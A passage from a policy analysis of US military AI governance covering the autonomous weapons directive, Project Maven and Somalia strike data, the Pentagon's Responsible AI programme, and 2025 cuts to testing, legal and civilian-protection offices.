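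Parnas had worked inside the programme, which gave authority to the technical argument he made in public, but officials could spend more money on SDI without answering him. The testing laws, by contrast, barred a weapon from full production until its tests were complete. Burton lost his post, but later programmes had to carry out the kind of testing he had pressed for.

A law's effect still depends on its wording. Hawley quotes another law in which Congress barred funding for missile defences that could fire on rising missiles without an "affirmative human decision". Patriot and similar systems required "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the term, and Hawley saw the requirement make little difference. Developers and commanders could claim to meet it as long as somebody was sitting at the console. The live-fire law is harder to claim to meet without actually doing so, because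 an inspector can check whether there is fuel in the tank.

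## The autonomous weapons directive, Project Maven and the ethical principles, 2012 to 2020

The rules for Patriot had required "positive human control". In November 2012 Ashton Carter, President Obama's Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which instead requires designers to make sure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

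### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published version, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has activated it, with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has picked. A missile sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of target does not count as a specific group.

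Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. At the first review, the officials check, among other things, that the weapon will either finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or stop or ask an operator, and that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they look for realistic test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a way of noticing when conditions have changed. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions or surroundings later change substantially.

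Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, provided that they select objects and not people as targets
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same condition about targets
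- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a radar

A Patriot battery defending an air base in automatic mode would fit the second exemption. The exemption allows for the speed of a mass missile attack, but senior officials therefore need not review the type of weapon whose automatic mode contributed to three deaths in 2003. The other requirements still apply to exempt weapons. The services must test them realistically, even if they buy them by a faster route that bypasses the operational test office, and must certify that operators are trained to exercise judgment.

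The Deputy Secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgency. The services must still carry out their separate weapons tests and legal reviews.

Outsiders cannot tell how often the review has stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a defence official declined to discuss individual systems. The review may have discouraged the services from proposing doubtful weapons, or the services may have designed weapons to fit the exemptions, and the public record would be the same in either case.

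### Judgment without a decision for each strike

The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite such a requirement although it does not exist. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. That person's judgment covers how, when, where and why to use it.

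Suppose a commander releases a drone over a stretch of sea for two hours to attack a certain class of warship, and nobody approves the individual target. If she has studied the area, knows what the drone's sensors confuse with a warship, and has confirmed that no ferry is due, she may well have met the standard even though she never sees the ship the drone hits. If she released the same drone on the same terms near a busy port without checking the traffic, she probably would not have met it.

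A good argument for the flexible wording is that the right amount of human involvement differs between a missile defence system and a drone hunting vehicles near a town. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) noted that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive requires that operators understand the screen and be able to switch the weapon off in time, and testers can measure both. But they have no measure of how much judgment is "appropriate", so their superiors can always answer that the level was appropriate for the mission.

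### The revisions of 2023 and 2026

The Biden administration reissued the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it had grown from 15 pages to 24, adding paragraphs on AI ethics, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review, and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the department's announcement, described the core as unchanged. The revision added the exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the main definition, though the glossary defines an operator as a person. Cyber weapons stayed outside the directive, and Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies covered them.

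President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Secretary 90 days to issue it and required annual reviews afterwards. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public statement of policy. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that Democrats in Congress feared the update would weaken safety protocols and human input.

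That same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved in the other direction with a draft defence bill that would put the judgment standard and the review process into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also require that people can supervise and stop these systems, that the systems record how they selected targets, and that the department collect data on failures and near misses. Most of the language came from Democrats, and the Republican majority accepted it. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so a senator could support it in order to speed up adoption or to restrain it.

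### Project Maven

Robert Work, an Obama appointee whom the Trump administration had kept on as Deputy Secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017. Drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work wanted software to find the few seconds worth looking at. He put the project under Jack Shanahan, then an Air Force lieutenant general working in defence intelligence.

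The software was an object detector, like the imagery analyst's launcher-finder. The team trained a neural network on thousands of video frames in which people had drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. The network then drew boxes on new video and gave each a label such as "person" or "vehicle". It did not establish whose vehicle it was or whether anyone should attack it. Video analysts were supposed to check and interpret the boxes, and a commander decided what to do.

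Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent, and at times below 10 per cent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions. "Accuracy" could refer to missed objects, false alarms or both, and the difference would matter a great deal to the people on the ground. Still, an analyst who sees a tool fail that often will probably keep checking it. Automation bias becomes a greater danger as the tool improves and its mistakes become rare, as they were for Patriot crews.

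A US strike in October 2019 may have killed civilians even though Maven correctly detected a vehicle and a person made the decision to attack. American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty monitor Airwars, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat said that he and two friends were in the vehicle, driving home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

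Google supplied some of the early software for Project Maven. In April 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract.

Defence officials defended Maven against the protest. Shanahan maintained that it was a surveillance project and not a weapon. That was a fair description of software that only marked video, though finding people and vehicles is an early step in attacking them. He later called the episode a warning that was better to receive in peacetime than on the verge of a conflict. Work conceded that the software might lead to a strike but argued that it could also save lives, and he criticised Google for pursuing AI research in China while turning down the Pentagon. Other contractors took over Google's part of the project, so the protest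 changed the military's suppliers more than what it bought.

The data company Palantir became the most important of them. Shabibi described how its Maven Smart System combined feeds from drones, satellites, radar and text reports on one display, which commanders could use to follow targets and plan strikes. This changed what people had to check. An analyst can compare a box on a video with the picture underneath, but a targeting officer looking at a symbol on a map may be relying on a detection, an intelligence report and a location that three other people or programs produced, perhaps at different times. In 2026 the Deputy Secretary told Pentagon leaders that the system would become a program of record, which gives it an established place in the budget, and US forces used it in the war with Iran.

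Directive 3000.09 never required senior review of Project Maven. It does not cover systems that are not weapons. Even if Maven counted as part of a weapon, its software finds and ranks targets for an operator, which makes it semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. In 2026 *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argued that the department should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That would close the gap, but it could also require the country's most senior defence officials to review routine changes to a map display. A narrower rule might cover only software that proposes targets.

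### Somalia before and after Maven

The military also sent Maven to Baledogle, an air base in Somalia, in December 2017. Its developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in Somalia going back to 2007. Its November 2026 analysis, by Namir Shabibi, compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below give the figures as Bot Mutiny reported them, and the third is calculated from the first two.

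| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the samples are small. If the true share had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time.

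The obvious rival explanation is that the rules for strikes changed. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Looser rules would probably increase both the number of strikes and the average harm per strike, because they allow riskier strikes that the old rules forbade.

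The timing supports this explanation. By published counts, the US carried out roughly 14 strikes in Somalia in 2016 and 35 in 2017, but Maven arrived only in December 2017. Common Dreams quoted figures of 63 strikes in 2019 but only 51 in President Biden's four years, when the software was better than it had been in 2017. Biden had tightened the approval rules, and Trump had withdrawn most American troops from Somalia just before leaving office. The number of strikes followed presidential policy, although nobody outside the military knows how much commanders in Somalia used Maven in those years.

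The looser rules can therefore account for much of the rise in strikes, and could also account for the higher toll per strike. Maven may also have contributed. The software was meant to find more targets faster, and its effect would be greatest when the rules allowed commanders to strike more of what it found. It would be better to compare April to November 2017, when the new rules applied without Maven, with the same months of 2018, when commanders had both. That comparison would still be rough, because the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used the software.

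The casualty records have weaknesses too. The two minimum figures add up to 104 deaths in four years, whereas Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gave a minimum of 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That total covers only strikes the United States declared or probably carried out, so the 104 deaths seem to include less certain cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the pre-2019 data, so the methods may have changed partway through the later period. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* criticised Airwars' 2023 count for attributing other forces' strikes to the United States.

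Official figures are no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in a strike near El Buur in April 2018. Amnesty International had already documented 14 deaths in five strikes, according to The Intercept (2019). The Pulitzer Center (2023) reported that the military's inquiry into the El Buur strike found that those involved had followed standard procedures. An inquiry limited to compliance cannot show whether the procedures, or any software that analysts used, made such deaths more likely.

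The Intercept published the same analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Deaths did rise after the military began using AI, but the article acknowledged that other factors contributed. Its more defensible finding is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir replied that the technology was critical to protecting civilians. The Pentagon has records of strikes with and without Maven, so it could test that claim by comparing similar strikes from each group.

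### Five principles

In mid-2018, soon after the Google protest, Pentagon leaders asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose ethical principles for AI. The board was a group of technology executives and academics who advised the Secretary. Carter had created it in 2016, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Over 15 months its members consulted officers, engineers, lawyers and critics of military AI, and held public listening sessions. They approved five principles on October 31, 2019. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them, with changes, in a memorandum of February 21, 2020.

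The principles apply to all of the department's AI, including systems such as Maven that the directive does not cover. They contain no tests or pass marks. The right-hand column below lists possible ways for an inspector to check an object detector against each principle.

| Principle | What the department adopted | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Pick a past use at random and find the named person who approved the model for it |
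| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Compare false alarms and misses across regions, styles of dress and types of civilian vehicle |
| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data and design | Take one old detection and reconstruct the model version, training data and settings behind it |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life | Compare the written list of uses with the usage logs, then look for a test covering each |
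| Governable | People can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and switch off a system that misbehaves | Feed in faulty data during an exercise and time how long the crew takes to notice and stop it |

The board wanted people to be responsible for the outcomes of AI systems as well as for their development and use, but the version Esper adopted leaves out outcomes. The board also wanted to avoid bias that would inadvertently harm people, while the department promised to minimise unintended bias and did not mention harm. But where the board had written what the department "should" do, Esper changed the word to "will".

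The reliability principle is probably the easiest to enforce. The imagery analyst with the desert-trained model could have cited it, because nobody had defined forest as a use for the model or tested it there. She could then have reported a breach of policy instead of an opinion about acceptable risk. But the department left the procedures for later. The memorandum gave her no new office to report to, and the programme would still have held the test data.

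All this happened in Donald Trump's first term. His administration left Obama's directive in force for four years, kept the advisory board that Carter had created, and adopted principles that the Biden administration later copied into the directive. This record is hard to reconcile with the view that Democrats write safeguards for military AI and Republicans remove them. Part of the explanation is that Work and Shanahan both served under Obama and Trump. The principles were also easy to adopt because they stopped no programme and set no error rate.

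The ethical principles also suited the administration's aims. The Pentagon wanted AI quickly because of China, and the Google protest had shown that it could lose suppliers whose engineers distrusted it. Publishing the principles gave those engineers a reason to take part. This fits an explanation based on shared political priorities better than one based on party. The same administration treated another safety concern quite differently in Somalia, where the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be harmed had limited the strikes it wanted to make.

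## Responsible AI becomes a Pentagon programme, 2021 to 2024

In 2020 Esper had committed the Pentagon to five ethical principles for AI but left the procedures for later. Kathleen Hicks, President Biden's Deputy Secretary of Defense, began to supply them on May 26, 2021. In the memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*, the Department of Defense (2021) kept the principles and added six priorities, or tenets:

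- governance, meaning clear policies and someone to oversee them
- the trust of troops, through training, testing, live monitoring and feedback from users
- tools and guidance for every stage of buying and building a system
- requirements, so that the documents stating what a new system must do also cover Responsible AI
- cooperation with universities, industry and allies
- a workforce with the right skills

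Requirements were potentially the most powerful of these, because a contractor has to meet them. The company that made the imagery analyst's tool for finding launchers could ignore forests because the contract did not mention them.

Hicks gave the work to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had set up in 2018 to spread the use of AI, and to a new Responsible AI Working Council. The council's members were colonels and civilians of similar rank from the armed services and more than a dozen offices, including the operational test office, the inspector general and the general counsel. It brought together many of the people who would otherwise hear about a bad model separately or not at all. The council could coordinate and recommend, but Hicks gave it no power to stop a programme.

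She wanted a final plan within 150 days, by October 2021. That month the centre's first head of AI ethics, Alka Patel, left after 20 months. The department took nearly nine months to name a successor, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon names new chief of responsible artificial intelligence*. It chose Diane Staheli, a researcher from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who saw the plan through to publication in June 2022, about eight months late.

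The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the six tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to particular offices. According to GAO, the services and defence agencies named their own Responsible AI leads, one of the first lines of effort they finished.

### An office whose main job was adoption

The department reorganised while the plan was overdue. Hicks ordered four bodies to merge into the AI office: the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the chief data officer's staff, a data analytics office and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers. The new office began work in February 2022. Under its founding order, the office was to make the department a "digital and AI-enabled enterprise" fast enough to preserve military advantage, according to the DoD Inspector General's 2024 evaluation of its governance work (*Evaluation of the Effectiveness of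 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's…*).

Responsible AI became a division of this office. The division's chief therefore lacked the independence of the operational test director and worked for an official whose success depended on getting AI into use. But safety staff who sit near the developers can catch a problem while it is easy to fix, and may get data that an outside evaluator would wait months for.

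### The toolkit, and what a programme manager had to do

The pathway's best-known product was the Responsible AI toolkit. In an interview published by the AI office (CDAO, *RAI Chief Diane Staheli*, 2022), Staheli said her team would first work out which tools the department needed and who needed them, then produce a basic set within a year. The team met that goal. Nextgov's *Pentagon releases responsible AI toolkit* (2023) dates the public release to November 2023.

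Staff shortages influenced the design. A July 2022 fact sheet from the AI office, CDAO (2022), said people with the relevant skills were scarce, especially in testing. The office wanted to help novices draft evaluation plans so that its few experts could spend their time reviewing them.

The toolkit is a website with questions for each stage of a project and a list of more than 70 pieces of software, most of them free and open source. Its assessment has six steps. For the launcher-finder they might go like this:

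1. The team identifies the laws and principles that apply and writes short "statements of concern". One might be that the model has seen mostly desert and could fail in forest.
2. It turns each concern into a measurement, such as the rates of false alarms and missed launchers on forest imagery.
3. It tries to reduce the problem by collecting pictures of forest, or by adding software that warns users when an image is unlike the training data.
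4. It measures again.
5. It records the results and decisions so that others can trace them.
6. After fielding, it watches for a fall in performance.

The guide to the site, the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, gives a similar example, recommending that a team building an object detector include tools that estimate how well the model can judge a given image. A contractor who followed that advice might well have found out about the logging trucks before the analyst did.

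But the contractor was free to ignore it. The guide describes the toolkit as voluntary and without legal or policy authority. Some questions carry the label "gate", meaning that the team should deal with them before moving to the next stage, but the team often has to set its own pass mark and can carry on regardless. At the end of 2023, a manager's obligations looked roughly like this:

| Step | Who had to take it |
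|---|---|
| Get permission to run software on a military network | Every software project |
| Obtain a legal review | Projects that develop or buy a weapon |
| Show plans for following the ethical principles and the pathway | Autonomous weapons going to senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
| Answer the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets | Projects run by that unit |
| Complete the toolkit's assessment | Nobody |
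| Pass the toolkit's gates | Nobody, though the AI office recommended it |

Only the first of these would clearly apply to a launcher-detection tool that marks objects on a screen. The officials who grant network permission focus mainly on cybersecurity.

The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, had already tried a stricter method. According to the unit's *RAI Guidelines 2022 in Review*, vendors and programme managers on its projects must answer set questions at the planning, development and deployment stages. That was easier for a small unit supervising its own prototypes than it would have been for the whole department.

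There was a reasonable case for starting with a voluntary toolkit. The AI office called the first version a "minimum viable product", and an untested compulsory checklist might have produced a lot of paperwork and few better models. To strengthen the toolkit, Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, slides by the acting head of Responsible AI and a naval intelligence officer, proposed using the autonomous weapons directive as a model for putting the same requirement into other policies. They also planned mock reviews, classified versions of the toolkit and a dashboard showing leaders the risks of many programmes at once. In December 2024 the office released a second toolkit, for generative AI.

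### Trust as a reason to go faster

The officials who ran the programme consistently argued that it would speed up adoption. They said that troops hesitate to use a system they do not understand, and that testing and documentation give them good grounds for confidence, so they adopt the system sooner and the military keeps its lead over China. Johnson and Hanna presented assurance as the programme's "value proposition" and listed removing barriers to adoption among its benefits. The toolkit's summary, CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, rejected the objection that Responsible AI gets in the way of troops and promised that it would bring "more fight" to the front line. According to the CDAO, Radha Plumb, who led the office in 2024, said of the generative AI toolkit that people had to trust AI tools before the department could speed up their use.

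The argument is plausible. Maven's first models were often wrong on unfamiliar terrain, which would have annoyed any analyst who had to use them, and better testing might have won those analysts over. The argument was also useful inside the Pentagon, because a test engineer who wanted three months to collect pictures of forest could describe the delay as the way to get more units to accept the model. In Feaver's terms, safety staff and civilian leaders appeared to want the same thing.

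The phrase "responsible AI" also suited people whose main interest was speed. Michele Flournoy, the Pentagon's policy chief under Obama, warned in a statement to the Senate that China might gain a much more powerful military. She concluded that the Pentagon needed to "accelerate—not slow—its adoption of responsible AI".

Trust can also be too high. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have been safer if they had trusted their system less. Officials often spoke of "justified confidence", which in principle allows for test results that lower confidence. But an office that promises faster adoption has little to gain from publicising such results, and a manager who hears that safety work removes barriers to adoption may be surprised when a tester tries to slow it.

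Foreign civilians had an uncertain place in the argument. Johnson and Hanna listed five groups that would gain assurance: troops and commanders, the department, industry, the American public and allies. The drivers of the logging trucks belong to none of these groups. The toolkit includes questions about possible harms, so a team using it could still consider the drivers. MeriTalk reported that Margie Palmieri, the AI office's deputy head, reduced the toolkit to three questions: whether the AI does what it should, whether it avoids doing what it should not, and whether users know how to use it. These cover reliability and part of human control. Someone else has to decide what the AI should be doing and how many mistakes about civilians are acceptable.

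The claim about speed was also hard to check. Staheli had wanted to measure whether the programme was having an effect, and in 2024 her successor still listed tracking its influence on mission success as something the toolkit would make possible. Without such measurements, the argument depended on leaders continuing to believe it. By the programme's own reasoning, a leader who decided that assessments slowed adoption would have a reason to drop them.

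Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, had already reached a similar view. He resigned in September 2021 and told the Financial Times that the United States was losing to China in AI. He blamed slow innovation, the reluctance of companies such as Google to work with the military, and long debates about ethics. He offered no measurement either, and most of the Responsible AI rules did not yet exist when he left.

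Outside critics tended to worry that the commitments were too weak. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had called the 2020 principles "a bit of an ethics-washing project" because words such as "appropriate" could mean almost anything, according to Input. Shanahan, by then head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, replied that vague wording would keep the military from being stuck with outdated rules. That is a good reason to keep principles broad, but it makes the detailed guidance under them more important, and that guidance was mostly voluntary. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, argued that AI ethics was then little more than a by-product of fear of rival powers. Hicks combined ethics and rivalry when she said that America intended to win its competition with China "not in spite of our values, but because of them".

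### Staff for civilian protection

The Pentagon's work on civilian harm began separately, in response to a mistaken drone strike and a newspaper investigation. On August 29, 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, American analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was working for Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. A drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general found no breach of the law and blamed the mistake partly on confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. That December, a New York Times investigation based on more than 1,300 of the military's own reports on alleged civilian casualties described faulty intelligence and almost no disciplinary action.

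Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan the next month and released it in August 2022. It had 11 objectives. Commands would employ specialists to study where civilians live and travel, and would use "red teams" to question whether targets had been identified correctly. The department would standardise its investigations and keep its records of harm in one system. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train and advise commands, and Congress wrote the centre into law that December. The department planned about 30 posts at the centre and more than a hundred elsewhere. Human rights groups broadly welcomed the plan but regretted that it did not commit the Pentagon to reopening old cases.

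The plan would also affect strikes that began with a model's output, though it was not mainly about AI. When the launcher-finder marked a truck, a specialist could ask who used that road at that hour, and a red team could ask why everyone in the room agreed.

These posts gave people dedicated time to pursue safety concerns, which the AI programme mostly lacked. The difference had little to do with party, since the same administration ran both efforts. Civilian protection had gained months of press coverage and supporters in Congress after a notorious strike, while the Pentagon had not attributed any comparable public disaster to AI.

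### Prohibited uses

Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on October 24, 2024, 12 days before the presidential election. It told agencies to use AI more and to manage its risks. An accompanying framework prohibited agencies from using AI for certain purposes, including:

- removing people from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons
- estimating civilian casualties before a strike, or whether civilians are present, without rigorous testing for that use and oversight by trained staff
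- tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights
- inferring someone's religion, ethnicity or political identity from biometric data alone
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issuing intelligence analysis based only on AI output without adequate warning to the reader

Other items banned unlawful discrimination and unlawful limits on free speech, which were already illegal. The rule on casualty estimates was more useful to someone inside a targeting programme. It allowed the practice only under certain conditions, so a tester or judge advocate could ask to see the test of a particular model for a particular use, and a colleague could no longer reply that testing was optional.

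The framework required risk assessments, realistic testing and human oversight for a further group of "high-impact" uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive those requirements, for instance if they would seriously impede critical operations. At the Pentagon that officer was the head of the AI office, so the official in charge of adopting AI would also decide when to waive the safeguards. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that national security agencies should not be left to police themselves.

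Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum at the National Defense University. He made almost the same argument as the Responsible AI programme, that people are slower to try a system when they doubt it is safe. By then the safety staff's case had White House support, but a later president could easily withdraw the memorandum.

### What the auditors found

Between 2022 and 2024, auditors published several reports on how the Pentagon was managing AI, including one each on its strategy, workforce and AI office. In March 2022 GAO compared nine of the department's AI strategies and plans with the features of a comprehensive strategy, interviewed officials and surveyed the department. None of the documents fully described the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI. The department's inventory of AI projects also left out classified ones, which are likely to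 include much of the work closest to combat. The department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations and carried out six. The seventh was to define who was responsible for what, and in August 2026 officials expected to finish that by April 2027.

After reviewing workforce plans and laws and interviewing officials, GAO reported in December 2023 that the department did not know who did its AI work. The department had described AI jobs on paper but had not marked them in its personnel records, and nobody had clear responsibility or a deadline for doing so. Leaders therefore could not work out how many AI specialists they had or how many more they would need. This made it hard to show that testing was short of staff, even when testers complained about it. In 2024 the department promised to mark the jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out GAO's recommendation in full.

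The inspector general's evaluation of November 14, 2024 covered the AI office itself. The evaluators had also planned to examine how the office bought and developed AI, but they found problems with its strategy and policy and limited the work to those. From January 2023 to June 2024 they read directives and drafts and interviewed officials from four offices. Hicks had wanted a charter for the AI office by June 1, 2022, but two years later it was still a draft. Officials blamed the delay on the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policies. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four bodies that had merged into the office, and the new drafts would cancel or absorb only six of them. The AI office and the department's chief information officer disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and so about who was in charge of it.

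John Turner, the AI office's acting policy chief, replied that the office already had authority under the department's 2023 AI strategy and had been following written guidance for months. He proposed blaming uneven use of AI on the department's separate, inward-looking organisations. The DoD Inspector General answered that the evaluation had found no evidence for that. Turner conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI.

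The evaluators also presented weak governance chiefly as a threat to the benefits of AI, much as the Responsible AI staff presented safety as an aid to adoption. None of these three audits tried to find out whether a particular system was safe, or how many teams had used the toolkit. The department issued the charter the same month, nearly two and a half years late.

### Documents and powers

The Biden administration gave its AI safety staff mainly documents. The main exceptions were the autonomous weapons directive, which required managers to show how they would follow the principles, and the October 2024 prohibitions on certain uses of AI. But the directive's senior review covered few systems, and the prohibitions came out less than three months before Biden left office.

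Leaders who agreed with the safety staff could still find it hard to give them power. The AI office could publish a toolkit by itself because a toolkit takes nothing away from other offices, but a charter has to settle which office decides, so any office that might lose a decision can object. Political alignment therefore seems to explain the programme's speeches and strategies better than its weakness, which owed more to staff shortages and disputes between offices. GAO's October 2026 audit, described in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), reported that the working council stopped meeting in late 2024. That was before the change of administration, which supports the same conclusion.

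Civilian protection had gone further, with a centre established by law and staff at the commands. But the law did not guarantee that a later Secretary would keep the centre's staff, and the next administration moved to cut them in 2025.

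## Cuts to testing, legal and civilian-protection offices, 2025

Between Donald Trump's return to the presidency on January 20, 2025, and the end of September, his administration made major changes to most of the Pentagon offices that could question a weapon or a strike. Few of these decisions were about AI, but they affected it because military AI had few inspectors of its own and relied on the same testers and lawyers as the rest of the military.

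### The inspector general and the senior lawyers

On January 24 the White House dismissed 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. All received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", according to an Associated Press report carried by AccessWDUN (2025). The law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. In September a federal judge found that Trump had broken that law but declined to reinstate the inspectors general because 30 lost days of work were not irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025).

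Storch's office published its critical evaluation of the AI office two months before he lost his job. The evaluation is unlikely to have been the cause, because the email dismissing him also went to 16 other officials. An acting inspector general ran the office until December 2025, when the Senate confirmed Platte Moring, a former judge advocate in the National Guard, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026). The office now uses "DoW", for Department of War, in its name. It kept criticising the Pentagon's leaders, most sharply in May 2026 over civilian harm. Storch's dismissal may have made its staff more cautious about which subjects they take up, but outsiders cannot tell how many reports they decided not to write.

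In February Pete Hegseth, the new Defense Secretary, removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. The Navy's top lawyer had just retired, which left all three posts vacant, according to *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hegseth told reporters he did not want lawyers who posed "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", as quoted in *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). Just Security pointed out that federal law forbids defence staff from interfering with these lawyers' independent advice.

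The Independent reported that Berger was dismissed after a right-wing social media account accused him of refusing to end diversity programmes. The accusation did not concern targeting or AI. The top lawyers set legal priorities and interpret the law for senior leaders, and do not work in operations centres. Judge advocates have the same right as before to ask how often a targeting model errs. But they also know that the Secretary removed two generals he considered obstructive, and nobody has measured how this affects the questions lawyers ask.

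### Civilian protection

Under a "Day 1" order from the administration, officials were to submit plans to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to a Washington Post report in the Daily Herald. Only Congress could abolish the centre, because it was written into law, but the Pentagon could remove its staff.

Hegseth first polled the military's top commanders on the civilian-protection programme, expecting them to agree that the work was "woke". A ProPublica investigation in Defense One, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), revealed the poll. He gave them three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or end the programme. Nine commanders chose the first, and two rejected all three and asked to keep everything. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, told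 Hegseth's staff that the programme had improved its accuracy, "making us more lethal". The Army's civilian leadership was the exception in wanting to end the programme.

Commanders had described civilian protection in the terms the new leadership preferred, but the cuts went ahead. The department's civilian-protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen. Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 posts, but kept only one person. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) recorded a fall in the centre's staff from about 40 to nine.

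The DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) found that two officials sent Hegseth proposals for deep cuts in February 2025 and that he had not formally answered by April 2026. Commands and services stopped work in the meantime. The Army stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025, and an official at one command told the evaluators that the command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might soon change.

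The evaluation also found failings that predated Trump's second term. The steering committee had taken until December 2024 to assign tasks to offices, and 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, so some of the plan would have been late under any president. In 2024 the Pentagon had also rejected a GAO recommendation to set measures of the plan's effect, so when the cuts came, the plan's defenders had no agreed figure for the harm it had prevented.

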